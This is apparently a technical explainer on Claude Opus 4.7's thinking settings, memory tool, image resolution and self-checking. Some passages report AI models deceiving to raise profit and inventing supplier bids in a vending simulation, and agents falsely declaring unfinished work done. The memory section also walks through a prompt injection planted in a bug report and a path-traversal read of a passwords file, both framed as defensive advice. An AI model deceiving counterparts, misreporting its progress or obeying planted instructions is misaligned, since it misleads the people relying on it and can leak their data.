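The software developer Vincent Schmalbach made the same objection. He wrote that Opus 4.7 no longer gives developers the "think this much" control, only an effort setting that guides the model's decision about how much to think.

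Losing the fixed budget matters less than it may seem, because the budget was never a strict limit; max_tokens is the only hard limit in either mode. But with a fixed budget, a developer could aim for 4,000 tokens of thinking and leave plenty of room for a long answer. Adaptive thinking has no such target, so long thinking can use up the tokens meant for the answer.

For a chat app with varied questions, adaptive thinking is probably the better default if the model judges difficulty well. A company that sorts a million similar documents has less to gain, since it already knows how hard each one is. It can turn thinking off on Opus 4.7 or choose a low effort level, but it can no longer set a small, fixed thinking budget for each document.

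### From optional to always on

Anthropic kept adaptive thinking as the only thinking mode on later Opus models and gradually removed the option to turn it off. The table combines the settings in *Troubleshooting thinking* with the dates in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

| Model | Release | Thinking modes | Thinking if the request does not mention it | Can API developers turn it off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
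| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Fixed budget | Off | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Adaptive, or fixed budget (deprecated) | Off | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Adaptive | Off | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Adaptive | Off | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Adaptive | On | Only at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Adaptive | On | No |

Developers who move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 and never set the thinking field can be surprised by the new default. The same request now produces thinking tokens, which they pay for and which count towards max_tokens. A later edition of AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns of this and advises developers to review their output limits.

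When Opus 5 runs without thinking, it also occasionally writes a tool call into its ordinary text, where the harness does not recognise it, so the tool never runs. Anthropic recommends turning thinking back on and lowering the effort level to save tokens. In the Claude apps, users cannot turn thinking off for Opus 5.

On Opus 5.5, the API returns an error if a developer sets thinking to "disabled" or gives it a fixed budget. Anthropic tells developers who used to disable thinking to choose a lower effort level instead. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 has a partial exception, a setting called between_tools that stops the model from thinking before it responds, but no Opus model accepts it.

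## Memory kept in files between sessions

Anthropic released its memory tool, which lets Claude read and write files that persist between sessions, alongside Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In April 2026, the company claimed only that Opus 4.7 is "better at using file system-based memory". It says the model keeps important notes during long work across many sessions and uses them so that new tasks need less explanation.

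File memory already persisted across sessions before Opus 4.7, and the tool works with every model since Claude 4. Some coverage still presented this improvement as a new feature. *Claude Opus 4.7 Is Out*, from VibecodedThis, reported that file memory "now persists across sessions". Anthropic's guide for users of the Claude apps lists five changes in Opus 4.7, none of which involves memory.

The model uses the tool to write text to a file in one session, and the text affects a later session only if the model reads it back into its context window. The tool does not change the model's weights, so the model does not learn from earlier sessions the way it learned from its training data.

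### How the memory tool works

To turn memory on, a developer adds one entry to the list of tools in the API request:

```json
{"type": "memory_20250818", "name": "memory"}
```

Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the request needs no other configuration. The API then adds text to the system prompt, including the line "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". It also includes instructions to record progress along the way and to assume that the context window could be reset at any moment. Every model that uses the tool gets this text, so checking notes first is not unique to Opus 4.7.

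In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model first calls a tool to list the /memories directory, and the application returns the names of two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. The model opens only the guidelines, where it finds an instruction to address customers by their first name. Reading files only when needed leaves more of the context window for the task.

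The model has six commands:

| Command | What it does | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| view | Lists a directory or shows a file | Lists two levels of folders with file sizes; cuts off text files after 16,000 characters, but the model can ask for a range of lines |
| create | Writes a new file | In Anthropic's reference version, fails if the file exists; developers may let it overwrite instead |
| str_replace | Replaces a passage | The old text must appear exactly once; if the model gives no new text, the passage disappears |
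| insert | Adds text after a given line | Line 0 means the beginning of the file |
| delete | Removes a file or directory | Removes everything inside a directory; the application should refuse to delete /memories itself |
| rename | Renames or moves a file or directory | Fails if the new name is already in use |

As with other tools, software outside the model runs the commands. For memory, that software is the developer's own application, so the developer has to write or install code for each command. /memories is only a label, which the application can map to a folder for each user, database entries or encrypted files. Anthropic supplies ready-made Python and TypeScript code for storing the files on a local disk.

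This arrangement lets the developer control where the notes are stored and how long they last. Anthropic still receives the text of any file the model reads, because that text goes to the API in the next request.

A team moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 can keep the same tool entry, code and files, so the new model can continue from notes the old one wrote.

### Memory in Claude Code and on Anthropic's servers

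Claude Code uses its own files to carry information between sessions. The best known is CLAUDE.md, where a team records its conventions, common commands and other project instructions. Claude Code loads the whole file at the start of every session. Anthropic's *claude ディレクトリを探索する*, a Japanese-language guide to Claude Code's project files, recommends keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because the model may follow a longer file less closely.

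A subagent can also write and update its own memory file, MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the file, up to 25 kilobytes, into the subagent's system prompt. The feature is off unless the subagent's settings include a memory field. The main session keeps separate notes, called auto memory, in the user's home directory.

Claude Code automatically loads CLAUDE.md and the start of MEMORY.md into the model's context, whereas with the memory tool the model has to decide which files to open. The model can therefore fail to use a note for different reasons. It may ignore a CLAUDE.md instruction that is already in its context, or it may never open the right memory file.

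Anthropic also hosts memory stores for agents, a beta feature described in its *Memories* documentation. Each memory is a text document with a path, like a file, but it is stored on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's. Before changing a document, software can send a hash, a short code computed from the text it last read. If another agent has edited the document since, the hash no longer matches and the server rejects the change, so the agents don't silently overwrite each other's notes.

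The hosted stores keep earlier versions of a memory for a time, even after someone deletes it. This makes a bad edit easier to undo, but deleting a customer's details does not erase them immediately.

All of these systems store notes as readable text. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that retrieve information from digital building models, contrasts this design with vector-based and graph-based memory. Vector-based memory turns pieces of text into lists of numbers and finds the ones closest in meaning to a query. Graph-based memory stores facts as a network of connected items. Plain files lack search by meaning, but a developer can open one and correct a mistake by hand.

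### Three sessions on one software project

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Its solution was to have a first agent prepare the project and later agents make progress step by step, leaving clear records for the next session. Anthropic now recommends a similar pattern for the memory tool, in which the first session creates a progress log and a feature checklist and notes any script needed to start the project.

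Suppose a developer wants to add password resets to the application that contains auth.ts. Her first request is long. She lists three features, explains that reset links must expire after 30 minutes, and mentions that the tests need a database that someone has to start first. The model finds an empty memory directory and creates two files before it writes any code:

```text
/memories/features.md
[ ] 1. Send a reset link by email
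[ ] 2. Make the link expire after 30 minutes
[ ] 3. End the user's other logins after a reset

/memories/progress.md
Setup: run ./start-test-db.sh before the tests
Session 1: planned the work, no code yet
Next: feature 1
```

The next day she opens a second session and types only "Continue with the password reset." The model reads both files, starts the database and builds the first feature. While testing it, the model discovers that the email service cuts off links longer than 200 characters, so it switches to shorter ones. It ticks off feature 1 after checking that the whole process works, and updates the log:

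```text
/memories/progress.md
Setup: run ./start-test-db.sh before the tests
Email service cuts off links over 200 characters
Session 1: planned the work, no code yet
Session 2: feature 1 finished and tested
Next: feature 2
```

In the third session, the developer can make the same short request without listing the features again, explaining the database or saying what is finished. The log also records the limit on link length, which she never knew. If that limit had appeared only in the second session's conversation, the model could have made the links too long again when it added the expiry time.

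Together, the two files take up fewer than 200 tokens. They do not replace the code, so the model still has to open the files it plans to change.

The checklist guards against two failures that *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes. Some agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context and left broken, unexplained code. Others found a partly built project in a later session and declared it finished. In the example, the two empty boxes show that work remains. The list can be much longer for larger jobs. The conference organiser AI Engineer describes the same pattern for a request to build a copy of the chat program Slack, where the plan is in a file called feature_list.json.

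A model that uses memory better might write down more useful facts, open the right file more often or act more reliably on what it reads. These are separate skills. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests whether an agent knows a user's preference and whether it acts on that preference. In one example, an agent remembers a pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Similarly, a coding model could read the note about link length and still write a 300-character link.

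Opus 4.7 needs a tool call each time it reads a memory file, and it tends to call fewer tools than Opus 4.6, so it could fail to check its notes. Developers who see this happen can name the file in the prompt or raise the effort level.

### Memory compared with compaction

Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary so that work can continue in the same session. A related method, context editing, removes only old tool calls and their results.

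| Method | What it keeps | When it acts | Available in a new session? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory files | Facts the model chose to write down | Whenever the model saves a note | Yes, if the application provides the same files |
| Compaction | A summary of the conversation | When the conversation nears the context limit | No |
| Context editing | The conversation without old tool results | When the conversation nears a token limit | No |

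When the API compacts the second session into a summary, the conversation already shows which problems mattered. The model has to save a note earlier, often before it's clear whether anyone will need it. But a summary may reduce the discovery about link length to "fixed a problem with email", while the note keeps the exact limit until someone changes it.

Anthropic suggests using both for long-running agents. Compaction keeps the conversation short, and memory holds the details that have to survive the summary.

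Some harnesses clear the context completely, leaving the model with only the information supplied by the harness or the files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company added context resets. Anthropic also used structured documents to pass information between sessions in a later harness with separate planning, building and evaluating agents.

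Opus 4.7's 1-million-token window makes compaction less frequent, but a new session still starts without the old conversation. Notes may also help within one long session, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a test result. On the MRCR test, Opus 4.7 was much worse than Opus 4.6 at finding a passage in a long conversation, and the model can avoid that kind of search by rereading a short file just before it needs a fact.

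### What can go wrong with stored notes

A wrong statement in a conversation normally disappears when the session ends, but if it is saved in a memory file, the model encounters it again every time it reads the file.

Suppose the developer switches email services after the second session. The warning about long links is now out of date, but the model has no obvious sign of this, and the memory tool does not check notes against the current code. Anthropic advises developers to delete files that have not been opened for a long time, but that does not remove an outdated note that the model reads in every session. Because Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, an outdated rule in its notes might also do more harm.

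A cluttered memory directory makes the right note harder to find. The memory tool's built-in description already includes an instruction to keep the directory organised. If that is not enough, Anthropic suggests also telling Claude to rename or delete irrelevant files and to create new ones only when necessary. Developers can also tell the model to record information only on certain topics.

*Librarian Agents* (2026) trains models to do this kind of housekeeping in large workspaces. Its agent can merge related files under a summary and delete redundant ones. It cannot delete the original documents, and each file it creates links back to its sources, so a bad merge does not destroy information. With Anthropic's tool, by contrast, one delete command can remove a directory and everything in it, and recovering the notes depends on the developer's backups.

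Private data can also end up in the files. According to Anthropic, Claude usually refuses to save sensitive information, but developers who need a stronger guarantee should have their application filter it out before saving. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack that extracts data from agents' memory. Those agents automatically save each exchange to a vector database, whereas Claude's memory tool stores only what the model chooses to write, so the attack does not show how easily file-based notes would leak. Giving each user a separate directory is still a sensible precaution.

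Memory can also prolong a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Suppose a stranger submits a bug report saying the team has agreed to send all login records to an outside address. If the model copies this into its progress log, in the next session it will find the statement among the project's own notes, with nothing to show where it came from.

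Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.6, but does not mention memory files in that claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, describes it as somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, although the company's safeguards closed the gap in practice. The security advice for the memory tool does not cover malicious notes. Developers can make such notes easier to catch by having the model record the source of each note and by reviewing changes to the memory files that came from outside text.

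Anthropic advises that the application work out where each file path really leads and refuse any location outside the memory directory. In a path, `../` means "go up one folder". If the memory folder sits next to a file called passwords.txt, an application without this check would return the passwords when asked to view `/memories/../passwords.txt`. Attackers can also disguise `../` as `%2e%2e%2f`. Anthropic's short sample programs for Go, PHP and Ruby leave the check out, so developers must add it before using them in production.

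Finally, developers should limit how large a memory file can grow and how much of it one view command returns, since a huge file could fill the context window that memory is supposed to keep free.

### Evidence that Opus 4.7 uses memory better

No published test appears to isolate the improvement Anthropic claims, and the company gave no figure for it in its launch announcement. A direct test would run Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through the same project over several sessions, in the same harness, once with memory files and once without. Researchers could also have each model continue from the other's notes, to see whether Opus 4.7 writes better notes or uses them better.

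When Anthropic launched the memory tool, seven months before Opus 4.7, it reported in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* that the tool and context editing together improved performance by 39% on an internal set of complex search tasks. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so adding memory raised performance by about 8% over context editing alone (139 compared with 129, if the baseline is 100). Anthropic did not report results for memory alone, and the figures don't measure the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

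The company also reported that context editing cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test, but that result is not evidence for memory.

Vending-Bench 2, a vending-machine simulation from the AI security company Andon Labs, looks more relevant because it requires consistent work over a very long period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year that includes negotiations with suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. A run takes many millions of tokens, far more than fit in the context window. The score is the average final balance across five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000.

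Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 at max effort, with $10,937, but not at high effort, so the gain may come more from extra effort than from better memory. The benchmark also uses its own system to manage the model's context, so the result does not test Anthropic's memory tool.

The model's business methods also affect its score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 used deception to increase profit, while the company found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 ended with $2,992 at max effort and $5,787 at high, although it beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all other evaluations. The large drop in score probably does not mean that its memory got much worse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record of $11,182 for Opus 5, which invented supplier bids during the test.

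Mem0's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.7's Memory on Complex Multi-Step Tasks* tests memory within a single session, without memory files. Each of its five tasks fits in under 4,000 tokens and asks the model to solve a problem in five steps, with a rule in the first step that still applies in the last. Mem0 makes memory software for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result.

In one task, the rule is that a database change must finish within 200 milliseconds. The last step proposes a simple change that would take far too long because it would rewrite a table of 800 million rows. A model that keeps track of the rule should reject the proposal. Opus 4.6 judged whether each answer broke the rule.

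Opus 4.7 failed two of the five tasks (40%) in each of two runs, while Opus 4.6 failed all five both times. Mem0 then ran Opus 4.7 on the same tasks three more times, and it failed 10 of 15 attempts. Mem0 had meant to compare effort levels, but OpenRouter ignored the setting, so these runs were in effect repeats of the same test. Opus 4.7 still did better than Opus 4.6, but by less than the headline 40% failure rate suggests.

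The repeats also weaken Mem0's conclusion that Opus 4.7 is reliable when it has only one rule to remember. In the database task, which had only one rule to remember, Opus 4.7 passed both original runs and failed all three repeats.

Mem0 next tested three of the tasks through Anthropic's own API, where the effort setting worked. Opus 4.7 passed all three at the lowest setting, but only one at high and one at xhigh. Mem0 ran each task only once per setting, so the results do not establish that more effort harms recall. Mem0 suggests its own product for tasks with several rules, but had not tested it with Opus 4.7.

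User reports add little evidence. One developer quoted by thezvi said he no longer needed much of his setup, partly because Opus 4.7 was "actually reading my claude.md". Since Claude Code loads that file automatically, the remark is better evidence that the model pays closer attention to instructions than that it takes better notes.

Research on agent memory has grown quickly in 2026, but results are still hard to compare. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) gave Sonnet 4.5 a folder of memory files but gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini a different storage system and different tools, so any gap between Sonnet and the other models could come from the harness. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for leaving out many memory designs and not testing them under the same conditions. It evaluates systems on 11 datasets and examines how they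 store, extract, retrieve and maintain information.

Of the benchmarks that *IFCMemoryBench* lists, MemoryArena comes closest to testing Anthropic's claim, because later sessions in its agentic tasks depend on earlier ones. Running Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on it with the same memory files would be a good first test.

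## Higher-resolution image input

Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to process images at up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side. The limit for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was 1,568 pixels. The API already accepted images of up to 8,000 pixels on a side, but it normally shrinks any image over the model's limit before the model processes it. With the higher limit, large images keep more of their detail.

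### How an image becomes tokens

According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the reference page for image input, Claude models process images in patches, which are blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. Each patch is one visual token, and Anthropic charges for it at the model's normal input price. The number of tokens in an image is:

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

The half-brackets mean "round up", because a partly filled patch still uses a whole token. A 1000×1000 image needs 36 patches in each direction (1000 / 28 ≈ 35.7), so it uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

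The API checks each image against two limits, one for the longer side and one for the number of visual tokens:

| Limit | Earlier Claude models | Opus 4.7 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer side | 1,568 pixels | 2,576 pixels | 1.64 times |
| Visual tokens | 1,568 | 4,784 | 3.05 times |
| Area those tokens cover | 1.23 megapixels | 3.75 megapixels | 3.05 times |

Anthropic's claim of "more than three times" as many pixels therefore refers to the area of the image. A 3840×2160 screenshot is scaled down for both models, but Opus 4.7's copy is about 1.77 times as wide and as high as Opus 4.6's. The gain is smaller for screenshots that Opus 4.7 can take at full size. Some of Anthropic's documents give the older limit as 1.15 megapixels, which would make the new maximum area 3.26 times the old one.

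If an image exceeds either limit, the API shrinks it to the largest size that satisfies both while keeping its proportions. The API then adds blank padding at the bottom and right until both sides are multiples of 28, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains.

For nearly all photos and screenshots, the token limit determines the final size. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075×1520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the API shrinks it to 924×1307 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 receives it at full size. Earlier models receive a whole A4 page at no more than about 112 dots per inch, while Opus 4.7 can receive one at about 196. Six-point type, common in footnotes, is about 9 pixels high at 112 dots per inch and 16 at 196.

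The limit on the longer side affects only elongated images, such as panoramas and tall phone screenshots. The API shrinks a 4000×500 panorama to 1568×196 for Opus 4.6 and to 2576×322 for Opus 4.7. Both versions are far below the token limit, so the side limit alone determines their size, and the Opus 4.7 version has only 2.7 times as many pixels.

### A 4K screenshot on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

A screenshot of a 4K monitor measures 3840×2160 pixels. At full size it would use 138 × 78 = 10,764 tokens, which is too many for either model.

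For Opus 4.6, the API shrinks the screenshot to 1456×819, which uses 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. One more pixel of width would add a 53rd column of patches and push the total over the limit. For Opus 4.7, the API shrinks it to 2576×1449, which uses 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens, exactly the maximum.

Both models charge $5 per million input tokens, so the costs for a thousand images are:

| Original image | Size on Opus 4.6 | Tokens | Cost per 1,000 | Size on Opus 4.7 | Tokens | Cost per 1,000 |
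| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000×1000 | Unchanged | 1,296 | $6.48 | Unchanged | 1,296 | $6.48 |
| 1920×1080 | 1456×819 | 1,560 | $7.80 | Unchanged | 2,691 | $13.46 |
| 2000×1500 | 1269×952 | 1,564 | $7.82 | Unchanged | 3,888 | $19.44 |
| 3840×2160 | 1456×819 | 1,560 | $7.80 | 2576×1449 | 4,784 | $23.92 |

The 1000×1000 image already fit within the old limits, so it costs the same and gains no detail. Enlarging it before sending would raise the price without adding information.

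Opus 4.6 receives 1920×1080 and 3840×2160 screenshots at the same size. Text that is 20 pixels high in the larger screenshot is under 8 pixels high when Opus 4.6 receives it, and similar letters can blur together at that size. On Opus 4.7, the same text is about 13 pixels high.

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen. If a developer shrinks the screenshot to 1280×720, the checkbox becomes about 5 pixels wide. At the largest size Opus 4.7 can process, it is about 11 pixels wide. At that size, the screenshot still loses more than half its pixels, so Opus 4.7 does not read a 4K screen at full detail.

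### Where a click lands

An agent that operates a computer works from screenshots. The harness sends one to the model, which returns the coordinates of the next click, measured in pixels from the top-left corner. The harness then moves the mouse there.

When the API shrinks an image, the coordinates the model returns refer to the smaller version. Suppose a developer sends a 1920×1080 screenshot with a Submit button at (1440, 720). Opus 4.6 receives the image at 1456×819, where the button is at (1092, 546), and returns that position. If the harness clicks at that position on the real screen, it misses the button by 348 pixels horizontally and 174 vertically. To hit the button, the harness must multiply both coordinates by 1920/1456, or about 1.32.

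Opus 4.7 receives the same image at its original size, so the coordinates it returns match the screen one to one. A team that relied on the API to shrink its images needs to remove its old coordinate conversion when it upgrades. Otherwise the harness would turn a correct (1440, 720) into (1899, 949) and click near the right edge of the screen. A harness that shrinks images itself can keep its conversion code, because it converts from the size it sent.

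Coordinates still need converting for images over the new limits. A 4K screenshot shrinks to 2576×1449, so the harness has to multiply each coordinate by about 1.49. A one-pixel error by the model therefore moves the click by about 1.5 pixels on the 4K screen, compared with 2.6 on Opus 4.6.

Screenshots from high-density displays, such as those on many Macs, need coordinate conversion even when the API doesn't resize them. A browser window of 1200×750 screen units can produce a 2400×1500 screenshot. This fits within Opus 4.7's limits, but the harness must halve the model's coordinates before clicking.

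Developers cannot reliably convert coordinates in PDFs, because Anthropic's servers turn each page into an image at a size developers do not control. Developers who need exact positions can create the page images themselves.

Anthropic's computer-use tool also used to shrink oversized screenshots without warning. In its May guide, Anthropic called the resulting coordinate mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The API now rejects oversized screenshots from the computer-use and browser-use tools, so developers have to resize them and convert the coordinates.

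For other images, shrinking remains the default. Developers can turn it into an error by adding this field to the image:

```json
"transformations": {"oversized_image": "error"}
```

The error message includes the largest size that would fit. This helps teams that use several models, since Opus 4.7 accepts a 1920×1080 image unchanged but an earlier model does not.

### When to shrink images first

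Opus 4.7 applies the higher limits automatically, so a team that keeps sending the same large images after upgrading pays more for them. Anthropic recommends shrinking images beforehand when the task does not need the extra detail. A shop that only wants to sort product photos into shoes and bags can send them at 1000×750 instead of 2000×1500, which reduces each photo from 3,888 tokens to 972. The saving also matters for agents that take many screenshots.

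Anthropic suggests starting at 1920×1080 for screen work on Opus 4.7, up from 1280×720 for earlier models. The larger size uses 2.25 times as many tokens, but Anthropic says it brings "a meaningful quality lift". It advises against sending native 4K screenshots, and against going below 960×540, where small buttons become hard to identify.

A developer can also crop the image to the relevant part of the screen, which saves tokens without blurring the text. The computer-use tool's zoom feature lets the model inspect a region more closely before it clicks. Opus 4.6 has this feature too, so it could already recover some of the detail lost in a full-screen image.

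Other popular techniques, such as splitting a screenshot into tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it, did not reliably improve click accuracy in Anthropic's tests. The choice of resizing algorithm made no difference. Placing the instruction before the screenshot did help, although Anthropic generally advises putting the image first.

### More pixels or better training

Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in its training as well as its image limits, so a higher score on a vision test does not show that the extra pixels helped. Researchers have to run Opus 4.7 at both image sizes to isolate their effect. The Opus 4.7 system card reports this comparison for two tests, according to longform.social.

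The first, ScreenSpot-Pro, tests whether a model can find a named button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. It has 1,581 tasks from 23 applications, including design programs and programming tools. The targets occupy less than 0.1% of the screen on average, and most of the screenshots exceed the older image limits. The second, LAB-Bench FigQA, consists of questions about complex figures from biology papers.

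Anthropic ran both tests at max effort, with and without Python tools. The last two columns split the total gain, in percentage points:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, old image limits | Opus 4.7, new image limits | Gain at the old limits | Further gain from more pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 57.7% | 69.0% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 10.5 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro with Python | 83.1% | 85.9% | 87.6% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
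| FigQA | 58.5% | 74.0% | 78.6% | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| FigQA with Python | 75.1% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 10.7 | 0.6 |

Without tools, the extra pixels accounted for almost half of the improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro and less than a quarter on FigQA. The rest came from changes to the model itself, presumably its training. Higher resolution helped more on ScreenSpot-Pro, as expected for a test built around tiny targets.

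The split is approximate. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 mainly on larger images, the model may do worse on small ones than it otherwise would. That would make the extra pixels seem to contribute more than they do.

With Python, the extra pixels add much less, probably because the model can use code to crop and enlarge part of an image and so depends less on the first view. The 0.6-point gain on FigQA is too small to mean much, since the test has only 181 questions and one point is about two questions. When Anthropic later graded the test again with a slightly different method, Opus 4.7's score with Python fell by a full point, to 85.4%.

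Mythos Preview's scores are further evidence that resolution is only part of the explanation. It had the older image limits, but longform.social lists it at 79.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, the same score Opus 4.7 got with three times as many pixels. With Python, it scored 92.8%, about five points more than Opus 4.7. It also scored slightly higher on FigQA, both with and without tools.

Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on two vision benchmarks without a further increase in image resolution. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic reports 82.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, up from 79.5% for Opus 4.7. On ChartMuseum, which tests visual reasoning about charts, the score rose from 70.3% to 75.8%.

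Other results for Opus 4.7 do not separate the two causes. On CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, it scored 82.1% without tools, compared with 69.1% for Opus 4.6. On OSWorld, where a model completes tasks on a simulated desktop, it scored 78.0%, compared with 72.7%. Opus 4.7 could use the 1920×1080 OSWorld screenshots at full size, while Opus 4.6 could not. But the tasks also require planning, and better planning would also raise the score. Anthropic later found that its OSWorld setup had underreported its models' performance, and it fixed a bug in the zoom tool and raised the token limit per turn.

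OfficeQA tests how well a model answers questions about long documents. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic gave the model the documents as extracted text, so the scores don't measure how well it reads scanned pages.

### A customer's clicking test

The largest reported improvement comes from XBOW, a company that makes software for finding security flaws in websites. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the company's "visual acuity benchmark", which contains 200 cases from real login pages. In each case, it should be obvious which of several small buttons to click, but the model has to give exact coordinates. Opus 4.7 scored 98.5%, while Opus 4.6 scored 54.5%.

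The difference is far too large to be chance. XBOW had avoided using Opus 4.6 for logins because its missed clicks slowed them down. Ziegler reports that Opus 4.7 was better at logging in than earlier models, even with XBOW's prompts unchanged.

However, the test is private, and XBOW is a customer Anthropic chose to quote in its launch announcement. The result also does not show how much the extra pixels helped. Ziegler writes that recent Opus models had been scoring worse on this test, with Opus 4.6 lowest. Those models all had the same image limits, so something other than resolution must have caused the decline, and Opus 4.7 may simply have reversed it.

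The size of XBOW's screenshots could also matter. If the screenshots exceeded the older limits and the harness did not convert the coordinates correctly, Opus 4.6 would have missed buttons it had located accurately. Ziegler does not give the image size, so this is only a possibility. Running Opus 4.7 on the same 200 cases at the older resolution would help settle the question.

In its May guide, Anthropic rated Opus 4.7's click precision as roughly equal to that of Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model with the older image limits. Sonnet 4.6 had been more precise than Opus 4.6, so XBOW's comparison with Opus 4.6 may make the advance look larger than a comparison with the best earlier Claude model for clicking would. Anthropic recommended Sonnet 4.6 for most clicking tasks and Opus 4.7 for those that needed stronger reasoning, particularly with high-resolution images.

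### An independent vision test

Roboflow (2026), a company that makes computer-vision software, ranked Opus 4.7 ninth of 63 models on its own set of vision tasks, with an overall score of 73.13%. The model did well at understanding objects (85.7%) and spotting defects (80%), but passed only 30% of the counting prompts. It took an average of almost 18 seconds to respond, which is too slow for live video.

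These scores come from a single run, and at least one category on Roboflow's results page has only 10 prompts, so small differences between models mean little. Roboflow's article shows where Opus 4.7 was strong and weak, but it gives no scores for Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether the new image limits improved performance.

The article also claims that Opus 4.7's new tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same input, but Anthropic reports that the same text can produce up to 35% more. The number of tokens an image uses depends on its size, and large images now use more.

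### What higher resolution does not fix

The weak counting result is consistent with Anthropic's warning that Claude's counts are approximate, especially for large numbers of small objects. More pixels can make each object clearer, but the model must still track which objects it has counted. For an exact count of screws in a tray, a specialised detection program is a safer choice.

The positions Claude gives are also approximate. Even when the coordinates match the screen one to one, it can choose a point just outside a small button. Anthropic advises developers to check positions before relying on them, and suggests keyboard shortcuts or a larger display scale for very small targets. Claude can also misread images that are blurred, rotated or under 200 pixels. Anthropic does not intend it for interpreting complex medical scans such as CTs and MRIs.

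When a request contains more than 20 images, the API may reject large images that it would accept in a request with fewer. Images from earlier turns count toward the 20, so an agent that takes one screenshot per step can pass that number quickly. Anthropic recommends keeping both sides of every image to 3,000 pixels or less in these requests. Shrinking each image to Opus 4.7's own limit of 2,576 pixels avoids the problem.

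Opus 4.7 accepts up to 600 images in one request, but they can't all be at full resolution. A full-resolution image uses 4,784 tokens, so about 209 of them would fill the context window. A developer who wants to send several hundred pages at once has to use smaller images or split the pages across requests.

Later Claude models keep the limits introduced with Opus 4.7. Anthropic puts "Claude 4.7 and later models" in the same high-resolution group, so an image produces the same number of visual tokens on Opus 5.5 as on Opus 4.7. A thousand 4K screenshots cost $19.14 on Opus 5.5, compared with $23.92 on Opus 4.7, because Opus 5.5 has a lower input price.

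## Checking its own output during long coding runs

The last of the five changes is that Opus 4.7 "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back", according to Anthropic's launch announcement. This is a trained behavior, with no setting to turn it on or off. Developers can influence it only indirectly, through the prompt, the tools they provide and the effort level, since the model tends to do more work at higher levels.

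Anthropic published no separate measurement of how often Opus 4.7 checks its work or how many mistakes it catches, and the announcement gives no such figures for Opus 4.6 either. Higher benchmark scores can't substitute for these figures, because a model can also score higher by making fewer mistakes in the first place.

The launch evidence is therefore mostly remarks by customers Anthropic chose to quote. Clarence Huang, a vice president at a financial technology company, said the model "catches its own logical faults during the planning phase". Ben Lafferty, a senior staff engineer, said it "fixes its own code as it goes". In its guide for app users, Anthropic similarly says that in office work Opus 4.7 is more likely to spot its own layout and formula mistakes before it hands over a file.

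### From plan to report

In the password-reset project from the memory example, links must also expire after 30 minutes. The model first plans what the code must do and what would count as success. A link should still work 29 minutes after the user requests it but fail after 31. After writing the code, the model writes two tests that move the application's clock forward, because waiting half an hour would be slow.

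The model runs the tests with a tool call and reads the output. The 31-minute test passes, but the 29-minute test fails because the link has already expired. The application's clock counts in milliseconds, but the code added 1,800, the number of seconds in half an hour, so every link expired after 1.8 seconds. The model changes the number to 1,800,000 and runs both tests again. When they pass, it reports what it changed and what it tested.

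If the model had written only the 31-minute test, the faulty code would have passed, so choosing the right check matters as much as deciding to check.

In a long run, the model goes through this loop many times, and later features build on earlier ones. An early error can spread through everything that follows, so it helps if the model checks each feature before listing it as finished in the progress file. The model can also get stuck in the loop, trying one failed repair after another. Genspark, another quoted customer, called resistance to endless loops the most critical of three strengths it saw in Opus 4.7.

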